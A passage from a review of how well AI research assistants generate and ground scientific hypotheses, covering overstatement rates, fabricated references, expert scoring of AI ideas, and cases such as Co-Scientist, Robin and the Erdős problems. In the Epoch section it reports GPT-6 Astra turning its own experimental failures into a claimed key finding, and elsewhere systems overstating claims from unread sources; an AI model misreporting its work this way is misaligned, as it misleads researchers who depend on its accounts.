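| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% |
| QUEST | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% |
| DR Tulu | 61% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

These scores involve judgement. Two people who scored 73 of the conclusions gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge model matched one of them 56% of the time. That person found material overstatement in only 62% of the conclusions where the model did. The large differences between systems are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

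The systems often had not read the documents they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna otherwise worked almost entirely from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which leave little room for an exception or a negative result. Giving Luna the full documents helped only slightly, as did telling it to match its claims to the evidence. Doing both reduced the share of materially overstated conclusions from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. A lost qualification can matter as much to a hypothesis as an invented fact, because an effect that appears in only one type of cell may not justify an experiment in another.

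An answer can also mislead by leaving something out, even if every sentence and citation is correct. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge answers about their own papers. One answer accurately described tests of a microphone array but omitted the first main test, from which the team had learned the most. A model developer noticed only that the answer lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it misrepresented the sequence of events. The researchers grouped such problems into 20 patterns. In a second round with ten more scientists, this list seemed to help them notice hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked.

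### Accurate reports of unreliable sources

None of the studies above measured how often assistants fail to check whether a paper has been retracted. Without that check, an assistant will miss the error even if it summarises a retracted trial accurately. The studies offer only indirect evidence about source quality. In Rao and colleagues' test, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, a discussion site, compared with less than 1% of the other two models' links. A Reddit post may suit a practical question, but it is weak support for a biological mechanism.

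Singha Roy and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which a single misleading document caused false conclusions in a finished report. Unreliable sources can also mislead automatic fact-checkers. One of the fact-checkers Abu Ahmad and colleagues used took some of its evidence from social media, so it could have approved a false claim because a post agreed with it.

### Scoring a hypothesis that nobody has tested

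The truth of a new hypothesis may depend on an experiment that nobody has done. In *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to predict results that researchers published later. Their benchmark, TruthHypo, uses a database of relationships that software extracted from biomedical papers. Models could consult relationships and papers from before 2023. The correct answers came from papers published from 2024 onwards, after the models' training data ended. Xiong and colleagues kept only relationships that several papers had reported, between items that the earlier part of the database did not connect.

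Each of the 2,024 questions named two items, such as a chemical and a gene, and the model had to predict whether their relationship was positive, negative or nonexistent. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was right 61.8% of the time from memory, 60.8% with retrieved papers, and 67.0% with retrieved papers plus the database of earlier relationships. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43.2% from memory to 39.6% with papers and the database. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 41.0%, so the smaller model had almost no useful ability to predict the relationships, and the extra material seems to have interfered with its predictions.

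Xiong and colleagues also measured how much of the reasoning behind each hypothesis had support in earlier papers or the database. On questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o mini was right 61.0% of the time overall, but 72.8% of the time when more than 80% of its reasoning had support. Well-supported reasoning is therefore a useful sign that a hypothesis is correct, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses with that level of support were still wrong.

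TruthHypo measures agreement with later publications, which can differ from the truth because a published relationship can be wrong and the software can misread a paper. "No relation" means only that the database contains none, so a model loses a point if it predicts a real but undiscovered relationship. The benchmark also tells the model which two items to consider, whereas a scientist usually wants an assistant to find a promising pair.

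### Fabricated references in published papers

Scientists do not always catch these errors before they publish. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central. They first searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed items that were not academic references and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for those titles in Google Scholar.

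A real reference can go unmatched because indexes have gaps and authors make typing errors. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 as a baseline and counted only the increase above it as fabricated. If the share had risen from 1.0% to 1.4%, for example, they would estimate that 0.4% of references were fabricated. This method can estimate the total but cannot identify which references are fabricated. It also assumes that ordinary errors did not become more common.

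By August 2025, the estimated share of references that were fabricated was 1.91% on SSRN, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% on bioRxiv. The steepest rise began in mid-2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. If the trend continued through December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the view that language models caused much of the increase. Most of the increase came from papers with a small proportion of unmatched references, rather than from a few papers full of them.

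Moderators at arXiv do not systematically check reference lists. They rejected papers with fabricated references more often than other papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv still got through. Among 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references that were later published in journals, 85.3% of the false references remained in the published versions. This figure may be somewhat too high if some of the references counted as false were real but poorly indexed works, which authors had no reason to remove.

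### How errors can return to later assistants

When a paper cites a work that does not exist, Google Scholar may create an entry for that work from the reference alone. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become much more common since 2024 in all four collections. An assistant that searches Google Scholar could find one and take it as proof that the work exists. If several papers repeat the reference, the work may even look well established. The audit has the same weakness, because it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that multiple papers had cited it. OpenAlex offers some protection because it drops references to works it has no record of.

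Fabricated references can also enter the training data of later models, because developers often train on the open-access papers that contain them. Zhao and colleagues argue that this will create a feedback loop, but they did not test whether a model had learned a false reference this way. They observed the entries in Google Scholar but did not observe an assistant using one in a proposal.

A false claim attached to a real paper could reappear more easily than a fabricated reference, because a search for the title would find the paper. If a published review credits a paper with a result that the paper does not contain, an assistant could later retrieve the review, repeat its claim accurately and cite the review correctly. A reader would then have to check the original paper to find the error, because the assistant's sentence would match the review.

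## What experts find when they review generated proposals

Researchers have asked some experts to read and score generated proposals, and others to search for the papers the ideas might have come from, spend months carrying out the ideas, or check single statements in finished reports. The experts' verdicts differ, partly because an expert asked to score an idea may never look for an earlier version of it.

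### Blind scores for human and AI ideas

In the best-known comparison of research ideas from people and a language model, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Some wrote ideas, and some reviewed ideas from both sources without knowing whether a person or the model had written each one. The model they tested is now old.

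An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the AI ideas. For each topic, it retrieved papers through Semantic Scholar, wrote 4,000 short ideas and discarded near-duplicates, which left about 200. It expanded these into full proposals and ranked them in a tournament of paired comparisons. A novelty check then compared each proposal with the ten most similar papers it found, and rejected only about 1% of the proposals.

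The reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel than the human ones and slightly less feasible. The researchers warned that even experts find novelty hard to judge. Reviewers who score an idea without searching the literature rely on memory, so they can overrate its novelty if they haven't read an earlier paper on the same idea or don't make the connection because it uses different terms.

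### Searching for where an idea came from

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 NLP researchers to assume that the AI had copied its proposals and to find the originals. They recruited the researchers through their professional networks, from five universities and two industry labs. About two-thirds were doctoral students or recent graduates.

The experts examined 50 documents. Of these, 36 were proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with the 2024 agent, on 12 topics that matched the experts' own specialities. The expert on each topic received five proposals and chose three to investigate. The other 14 were examples that AI developers had already published: four proposals from the 2024 study and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that writes whole machine-learning papers.

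When a document scored 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the supposed source's authors and adjusted the score based on their replies.

| Score | Meaning | Share of documents | Share confirmed by source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers part by part | 18% | 14% |
| 4 | Much of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match | 32% | – |
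| 2 | Very slight similarity | 28% | – |
| 1 | Completely new | 4% | – |

The headline figure of 24% includes only the 12 documents whose scores of 4 or 5 were confirmed. Another 12% had such scores, but these were not confirmed because the source authors could not be reached.

The paper's counts imply that source authors replied about 18 documents that experts had first scored 4 or 5. After the replies, twelve kept a score in that range and six dropped to 3 or 2. The confirmation step therefore cleared a third of these documents, even though authors may be quick to see their own work in somebody else's.

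Gupta and Pruthi call the overlap plagiarism, but neither the scale nor the emails show how it arose. The model may have reproduced a paper from its training data or derived the same method from the same background literature. The difference hardly matters to a scientist about to spend months on the idea.

Several features of the design could have raised the figure. The instructions stated the study's hypothesis and recommended a mindset that began "I am suspicious of LLMs being able to generate novel research". Experts could also choose the three proposals that most resembled something they knew. Other features could have lowered the figure, since the experts had limited time and could count only papers available by April 2024. Even without any bias, the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 50 runs from about 14% to 37%.

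### How much the reviewer's task explains

The two studies mostly used different documents, so comparing their results directly doesn't isolate the effect of the task. For instance, the proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated came from a pool of 500 ideas per topic rather than 4,000, which might have made them slightly worse.

The four published examples from the 2024 study avoid that problem, because experts examined the same text under both sets of instructions. When Gupta and Pruthi's experts searched for sources, they gave one of the four a 5 and another a 4, and the source authors confirmed both. The one that received a 5, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", proposed a way to estimate how sure a language model is of its answers. Its method matched a 2023 paper's part by part but renamed the components, for example calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph".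 The 2024 reviewers had not noticed the match. The four examples are too few to give a rate and weren't chosen at random, but they show that competent reviewers can miss a close match when they aren't looking for one.

The change of task can explain why the AI ideas scored higher than the human ones only if the AI ideas contained more hidden overlap. The 2024 reviewers were not asked to look for the sources of either set of ideas, so any hidden overlap would have inflated both sets of scores.

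Among the 43 ideas from the 2024 study that researchers later carried out, the AI ideas had an average novelty score of 5.78 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.91. As a rough calculation, suppose that 24% of the AI ideas were copies that deserved a 1, and that the rest kept their average. The AI average would fall to about 4.63 (0.76 × 5.78 + 0.24 × 1), below the human average. But if 7% of the human ideas were also copies, the human average would fall to about the same level, and with any larger share the AI ideas would be ahead again. The ranking therefore depends on how often the human ideas overlapped with earlier work, which neither study measured.

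### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out ideas from their 2024 study. Each participant received a random idea from the topics they preferred. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, 19 working on human ideas and 24 on AI ideas. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours each, and submitted their code and a short paper. They could change experimental details such as the dataset, but not the core method. A new group of 58 experts wrote 181 reviews without knowing where the ideas had come from.

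| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The second group of reviewers may have marked more strictly than the first, but that would have affected both kinds of idea, so the difference between the two drops is more informative than either drop alone.

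It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. They scored higher on every measure, but none of the differences was statistically significant when the reviews were averaged into one score per idea. When each review is treated as a separate data point, the human lead is significant on every measure in the table except novelty. The first analysis is safer because reviews of the same project are not independent.

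The reviewers' comments help to explain the fall. Before the experiments, many reviewers assumed an idea would work when they scored it. Afterwards they could see that "Empathetic Cascading Networks", for example, did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the ideas alone had almost entirely overlooked.

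Some AI proposals also called for more work than anyone could finish in three months. One included a plan to have native speakers of several languages judge the results. This plan excited the proposal's first reviewers, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a later reviewer marked that as a weakness. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas. Excluding those six did not change the main result.

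The fall in effectiveness is good evidence that experts had overestimated whether the AI ideas would work. The fall in novelty is harder to interpret. A finished paper gives more technical detail than a proposal, so reviewers may have recognised existing methods. Disappointing results may also have made the whole project seem less original, which is consistent with the high correlation between the overall score and all the separate measures. Nobody searched for earlier versions of the ideas, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

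Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, excitement scores before and after were moderately negatively correlated. A scientist may therefore gain little by picking the most exciting proposal from a generated list, at least for ideas of this kind.

### Checking single statements in Kosmos reports

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, takes a research goal and a dataset, then spends up to 12 hours alternating between analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses. In an average run, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The experts marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature,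 and as refuted if their work gave a different result.

The experts found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| From the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The low figure for interpretation matters most here because a hypothesis is usually an interpretation of data and earlier papers. The figure comes from only 19 statements, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 77%, but chance alone is still unlikely to explain the gap between interpretation and the other types. Hirsch and colleagues found a similar pattern in research reports, where errors were far more common in summaries of several pages than in snippets from a single page.

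Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The evaluators also noted that it made claims that were too strong. A typical Kosmos report presents three or four discoveries, each supported by about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, about five of those 25 would be wrong, and the reader would not know which ones.

The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. This kept them from simply accepting its evidence, but it also means that the audit did not check whether the citations supported the statements, so a true statement with the wrong reference could pass. The developers chose the three reports, which they describe as representative, so the figures may not hold for other datasets.

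The audit also did not test whether the findings were new. Separately, academic groups that worked with the developers rated the valuable findings from their own runs as moderately to completely novel, but they relied on judgement, as in the 2024 study, and did not search systematically for earlier work. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and significant, and that experts need a lot of time to assess this.

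### Newer models and other fields

The agent behind most of the ideas in the first three studies ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so newer systems might do better. Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, compared five ways of generating a proposal. Six experts in fields that included climate science, chemistry and manufacturing each rated five anonymous proposals, one from each workflow, on a scale from 0 to 5:

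| Workflow | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated self-criticism and revision | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Evolutionary search, based on Sakana AI's system | 3.50 | 2.67 |
| Division into subquestions, with GPT-5.1 Deep Research | 3.83 | 3.00 |
| Debate between agents, based on Google's Co-Scientist | 4.17 | 3.00 |
| Many abstracts in one long prompt, with Gemini 3 Pro | 4.17 | 2.83 |

Each average comes from six ratings, so the gap between 3.83 and 4.17 is a total of two rating points. The paper's summary gives the subquestion workflow a novelty score of 4.17, which the paper's results do not support. The clearest result is that self-criticism scored poorly, which makes sense if a model's criticism of its own idea adds no new information about the literature. Differences between fields mean very little because most fields had only one expert.

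Saraogi and colleagues argue that well-designed workflows can reduce plagiarism. However, their experts rated how original the proposals seemed and did not search for sources. Expert reviewers working under much the same conditions had missed the copying in "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", so high originality ratings are weak evidence that a workflow avoids plagiarism.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length so low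 that 22% of runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Epoch's tasks also include coding and graphic design, so a model's average score is a poor measure of how often its research ideas repeat earlier work.

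Researchers can also judge an idea by measuring how well it works. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which recent models tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The models could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best efforts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. The test covered only one technique, and the researchers call the results early.

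The focus on language processing could bias the overlap figure in either direction. The ideas in the 2024 study were limited to new ways of prompting language models, and in such a crowded subject a new idea is more likely to resemble an old one. Researchers in this field also post most of their papers openly, which makes sources easier to find. Where much of the literature is behind paywalls, an expert might find fewer matches even if just as many existed.

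### Human ideas overlap with earlier work too

People also propose ideas that others have already pursued, but none of these studies shows how often. The 2024 study and the execution study included human ideas but did not systematically search for their sources. Gupta and Pruthi searched for sources but examined only AI-generated documents. The workflow comparison and the Kosmos audit neither included human ideas nor systematically searched for sources.

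In a side analysis, Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles of about 100 AI proposals on each topic with those of 100 human papers. The AI titles had on average only 76% of the spread of the human titles. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise compares the overall distribution of AI ideas with that of ideas in published papers. Such comparisons can show whether models produce a narrower range of ideas than people do, but the range doesn't determine whether the ideas are new or copied.

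Automated judges could make a human baseline easier to measure, but Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts. For now, a fair comparison would need experts to search for the sources of human and AI proposals written in the same format, without knowing which were which or what result the researchers expected. It would also need to be much larger than the existing search. If 24% of AI proposals and 12% of human ones were close copies, a study would need about 160 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three proposals per expert, that would take 107 experts, about as many as the 2024 study recruited.

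## Documented cases of rediscovery and missed prior work

Until someone runs such a comparison, the most detailed evidence comes from individual cases in which people traced a publicised result back through the literature. The best documented cases involve three Co-Scientist proposals in biomedicine, a drug suggested by the Robin system, and problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### Bacterial DNA that borrows virus tails

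Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can move from cell to cell with the help of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that injects it. A cf-PICI makes its own heads but no tails. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how identical cf-PICIs had got into many bacterial species, since a phage can usually infect only one species or strain. After years of experiments, they found that the tailless heads leave the cell and attach to tails from phages that infect other species.

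The team had not published this when they asked Co-Scientist the question in 2024. They chose a problem they had already solved because testing a new answer could have taken years, according to Levey in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Within two days the system returned five ranked hypotheses. The first, that the heads interact with tails from a wide range of phages, matched the mechanism the laboratory had confirmed, according to *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025). Penadés suspected that somebody had broken into his computer, so he emailed Google to check. Google confirmed that the system had not seen his results, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026).

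But much of the answer was already public. In March 2025 New Scientist reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by Penadés's own team, whose title stated that these elements steal phage tails to spread. At the time, the team thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell, which would have confined it to that phage's hosts. They learned later that the heads can also pick up tails outside the cell. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

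ArnoldIT's blog post *Google AI* (2025) relays this criticism and criticizes the BBC's coverage for leaving out the 2023 paper. Google DeepMind's 2026 account also leaves out the paper and describes the result as "known only inside his lab", which is accurate for the final experiments but not for the idea of tail theft.

Accounts also differ on what the system was given. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) lists Costa's research question, his introduction and his list of references. *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes only public information from before the discovery, while Levey includes private documents among the system's sources. All three could be right if the private document was an introduction based on public papers. Even then, a reference list compiled by people who know the answer helps a great deal because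 it picks out the relevant papers from thousands of others. The case therefore tests how well the system combines papers and provides almost no evidence of how well it finds them.

Some evidence suggests that the system did more than copy. Dolan reports that other leading models failed to produce the correct hypothesis. If they had the same material, the answer can't have been obvious from the 2023 paper. New Scientist suggested another explanation, that the system simply missed the supposed limit that had held the researchers back. Considering that limit and rejecting it would be much more impressive than never noticing it, but both lead to the same hypothesis, so the output doesn't show which happened.

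Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that Google's study was "more of a showcase paper" than a technical account, and that other scientists would have to work with Google to repeat it. Gottweis and colleagues found that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research, so the other four may matter more to the laboratory than the first.

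### Drugs for liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, asked Co-Scientist for treatments for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It proposed three types of drug, which block histone deacetylases (HDACs), DNMT1 and BRD4, all proteins that affect which genes are active. Peltz chose two other targets himself because they had more support in the fibrosis literature.

Peltz's team tested the drugs on organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of human liver cells. The HDAC and BRD4 inhibitors reduced fibrosis, a DNMT1 inhibitor was too toxic, and neither of Peltz's choices worked. Vorinostat, an HDAC inhibitor that doctors already use against cancer, worked best. It blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026).

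Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs worked and neither of the other two did, but with only five drugs this is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chose better. If the two drugs that worked were spread at random among the five, both would be Co-Scientist's 30% of the time, because three of the ten possible pairs consist entirely of its choices.

In 2025 Google presented the targets as new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics objected in New Scientist that the drugs were all well established as antifibrotic and that nothing was new. Older papers support this for two of the three types. In 1999 Niki and colleagues reported that an HDAC inhibitor suppressed the change of certain rat liver cells into scar-producing cells. In 2015 Ding and colleagues reported in *BRD4 is a novel therapeutic target for liver fibrosis* that a BRD4-blocking drug reduced liver fibrosis in mice. A search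 for the target and the disease should have easily found that paper.

Peltz has defended the narrower point that vorinostat had received little attention as a treatment for liver fibrosis. His PubMed search found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis, seven of which mentioned the drug. Dolan reports that four of the seven had nothing to do with fibrosis and one only listed vorinostat in a table, so two had tested it directly. Vorinostat was therefore a neglected candidate but not a new one. Google DeepMind now describes one of the successful drugs as linked to liver fibrosis in only "a handful of papers", which is a fair summary. The press release for the Nature paper on Co-Scientist, as published by Nature Asia, was less careful and credits Co-Scientist with discovering "new drug targets" for the disease.

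Peltz deserves some of the credit for the direction of the search. Google DeepMind emphasises that Co-Scientist's suggestions favoured drugs that reshape gene activity over drugs that target a single fibrosis pathway. But Peltz's prompt had told the system to look at epigenomic mechanisms, which are chemical changes that alter gene activity, and he was already writing a grant application on that subject.

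The experiment still suggests a practical use for such a system. The system drew attention to a drug already supported by two direct studies, in a literature too large for anyone to read, and the drug worked in the organoids. A scientist might reasonably prefer that to an idea with no supporting evidence. But it would be a mistake to fund the work as the first test of HDAC or BRD4 inhibitors against fibrosis.

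### KIRA6 and the reason it works

Co-Scientist proposed KIRA6 for acute myeloid leukaemia (AML) because the compound blocks the stress-response protein IRE1α. *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) states that KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harmed healthy control cells, and that nobody had tested it in AML before.

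Whether that statement is true depends on what counts as a test. *The IRE1α Inhibitor KIRA6 Blocks Leukotriene Biosynthesis in Human Phagocytes*, from 2022, describes giving KIRA6 to MM6, a cell line from a patient with AML. The researchers used the line as a stand-in for healthy immune cells. They measured leukotrienes, molecules that promote inflammation, and weren't trying to find out whether the drug killed the cells. So researchers had already given KIRA6 to AML cells, although Co-Scientist may still have been the first to propose it as a treatment. A search for "KIRA6" and "leukaemia" could easily miss the paper, because its title mentions phagocytes, a type of immune cell, but not leukaemia.

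The same paper casts doubt on the reasoning behind the proposal. When the researchers silenced the gene for IRE1α, KIRA6 reduced leukotriene production just as before. A different IRE1α inhibitor had no significant effect. KIRA6 must therefore have acted on something else.

Other laboratories had reached similar conclusions. *Stress-induced inflammation evoked by immunogenic cell death is blunted* (2021) reports that KIRA6 still blocked an inflammatory signal after researchers deleted the IRE1α gene from melanoma cells, and traces the effect to another protein, HSP60. *The unfolded protein response modulators GSK2606414 and KIRA6 are potent KIT inhibitors* (2019) reports that the compound also blocks KIT, even in cells without IRE1α. This finding is the most relevant of the three because AML cells often carry KIT, a growth-signal receptor that is mutated in some patients. KIRA6 could be killing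 leukaemia cells partly or wholly by blocking KIT.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *IRE1α Is a Therapeutic Target for Cystic Fibrosis Airway Inflammation* (2021) treats KIRA6 as fairly selective and states that it inhibits KIT only at higher doses, citing a dissociation constant of 10.8 micromolar, which indicates weak binding. But in the 2019 experiments, KIRA6 blocked KIT activation in living cells at much lower concentrations. An assistant that retrieved only the cystic fibrosis paper could report it accurately and still falsely reassure a scientist.

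*IRE1α Inhibitors as a Promising Therapeutic Strategy in Blood Malignancies*, a 2022 review, also reports that two other compounds that block IRE1α in a similar way failed to reduce cell survival in a screen of more than 300 tumour cell lines. The review suggests this may be because cells in flat cultures make less use of the IRE1α pathway. One of the two compounds, KIRA8, did work against myeloma cells in three-dimensional culture. But if other IRE1α inhibitors leave most tumour cells alive and KIRA6 kills leukaemia cells, it becomes more likely that KIRA6 acts on some other protein.

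All five papers are free to read, so a paywall would not have kept them from Co-Scientist. The next experiment is to delete IRE1α from AML cells and add KIRA6. If the cells still die, the system found a useful compound for the wrong reason. A chemist who then tried to improve KIRA6 by making it more selective for IRE1α could remove the property that kills the cells.

### Robin and ripasudil

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, searches the literature, proposes experiments and analyses the results. Its developers asked it for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In a healthy eye, the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, engulfs and digests worn-out parts of the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. Robin proposed boosting this process and eventually chose ripasudil, a drug that blocks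 the enzyme Rho kinase and that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. In laboratory tests, ripasudil raised phagocytosis to 1.89 times the level in cells that received only the solvent.

Both parts of the reasoning for the drug had already been published, although according to Nature Asia nobody had previously proposed the drug itself for this condition. In 2015 Zandi and colleagues identified one form of Rho kinase as a target for treating macular degeneration. In 2018 Inana and colleagues reported that phagocytosis by these retinal cells declines in the disease and that a cell-based treatment could restore it.

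Neither paper refutes the claim that ripasudil was a new suggestion for the dry form of the disease, and that claim may well be correct. Zandi and colleagues studied how Rho kinase affects immune cells, and their treatment experiments in mice focused on the growth of abnormal blood vessels, which is a feature of the "wet" form. Inana and colleagues used cells from umbilical cord tissue rather than a drug. However, Robin was not the first to connect Rho kinase with macular degeneration or to suggest restoring phagocytosis.

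*Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* summarises a commentary by Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who says that both systems' successful hypotheses mostly recombine known facts about drugs and biological pathways. This is no reason to dismiss them, since Don Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease was also a recombination. But it does make novelty harder to establish, because any reader of the same papers could have made the same connection. Google DeepMind acknowledges that scientists want hypotheses that are both new and supported by the literature, but that an agent tuned to avoid errors tends to drift towards what is already known.

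### The Erdős problems

The clearest public mistake of this kind comes from mathematics, as does the best evidence that assistants can find papers that experts have missed. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed and marks each one as open or solved. "Open" meant that Bloom did not know of a solution, so the label's reliability depended on what he and the site's visitors had read.

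In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. The model had found these results in existing papers by searching the literature, but many readers thought it had proved them itself. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, explained that the model had found only existing solutions, but argued that this was still valuable because the mathematical literature is hard to search.

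Bubeck had a point, because a mathematician may prove a general theorem that settles an Erdős problem as a special case without mentioning Erdős, and a keyword search will miss it. The model had to recognise that two differently worded statements were about the same thing. Its finds are strong evidence that it can do this, since anyone can check the papers. They don't show what share of such papers it can find, because nobody knows how many solutions remain unnoticed in the literature.

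A larger study soon found more cases. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities ran Aletheia, a system built on Gemini, on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Aletheia filtered its own answers, then mathematicians graded the answers that remained and searched for earlier solutions.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
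| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate solutions that experts graded | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and answering the question Erdős intended | 13 |
| No earlier solution found | 5 |

The drop from 63 to 13 came from answers that were valid only for an unintended reading of the problem. Erdős's wording sometimes allowed a reading that made the problem trivial. A proof checker would not have caught these answers, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid.

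Eight of the 13 remaining problems already had published solutions. The system identified some of these, but for others it produced a seemingly original proof and the researchers found the earlier one afterwards. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without any sign that it has done so.

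Even the five apparently new solutions may have earlier versions that the researchers' search missed. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof of Erdős Problem 281, which concerns sets of whole numbers that leave particular remainders on division. Nobody knew of an earlier solution at first, but a contributor to Bloom's site soon noticed that the result follows from two old theorems. One, by Claude Ambrose Rogers, appeared in a 1966 book. Harold Davenport and Erdős himself proved the other in 1936, more than 40 years before Erdős published the problem.

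The model's proof took a different route, so it was not copied. The case falls between a rediscovery and a new result, because no earlier paper seems to have stated the answer, but anyone who combined the two theorems could have derived it in a few lines. Searching for an existing solution would not have settled whether the result was new, since no single document contained one.

One way to rule out copying is to test models on problems whose answers have never been public. In February 2026, mathematicians ran the First Proof challenge, with ten research problems they had kept unpublished. Google DeepMind reports that Aletheia solved six within the week allowed, the best result of any entrant. Models can therefore prove results they could not have looked up. The final finding in the bacterial case was also unpublished. In both cases, however, the facts and ideas needed for the answer could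 still have been published.

### Why successful cases contain so many rediscoveries

All of these cases came to light because a company announced a success and critics then checked it. People rarely announce hypotheses that failed in the laboratory, and few search for the sources of an idea that attracted no attention. In January 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao similarly warned that people report AI tools' successes on the Erdős problems far more often than their failures.

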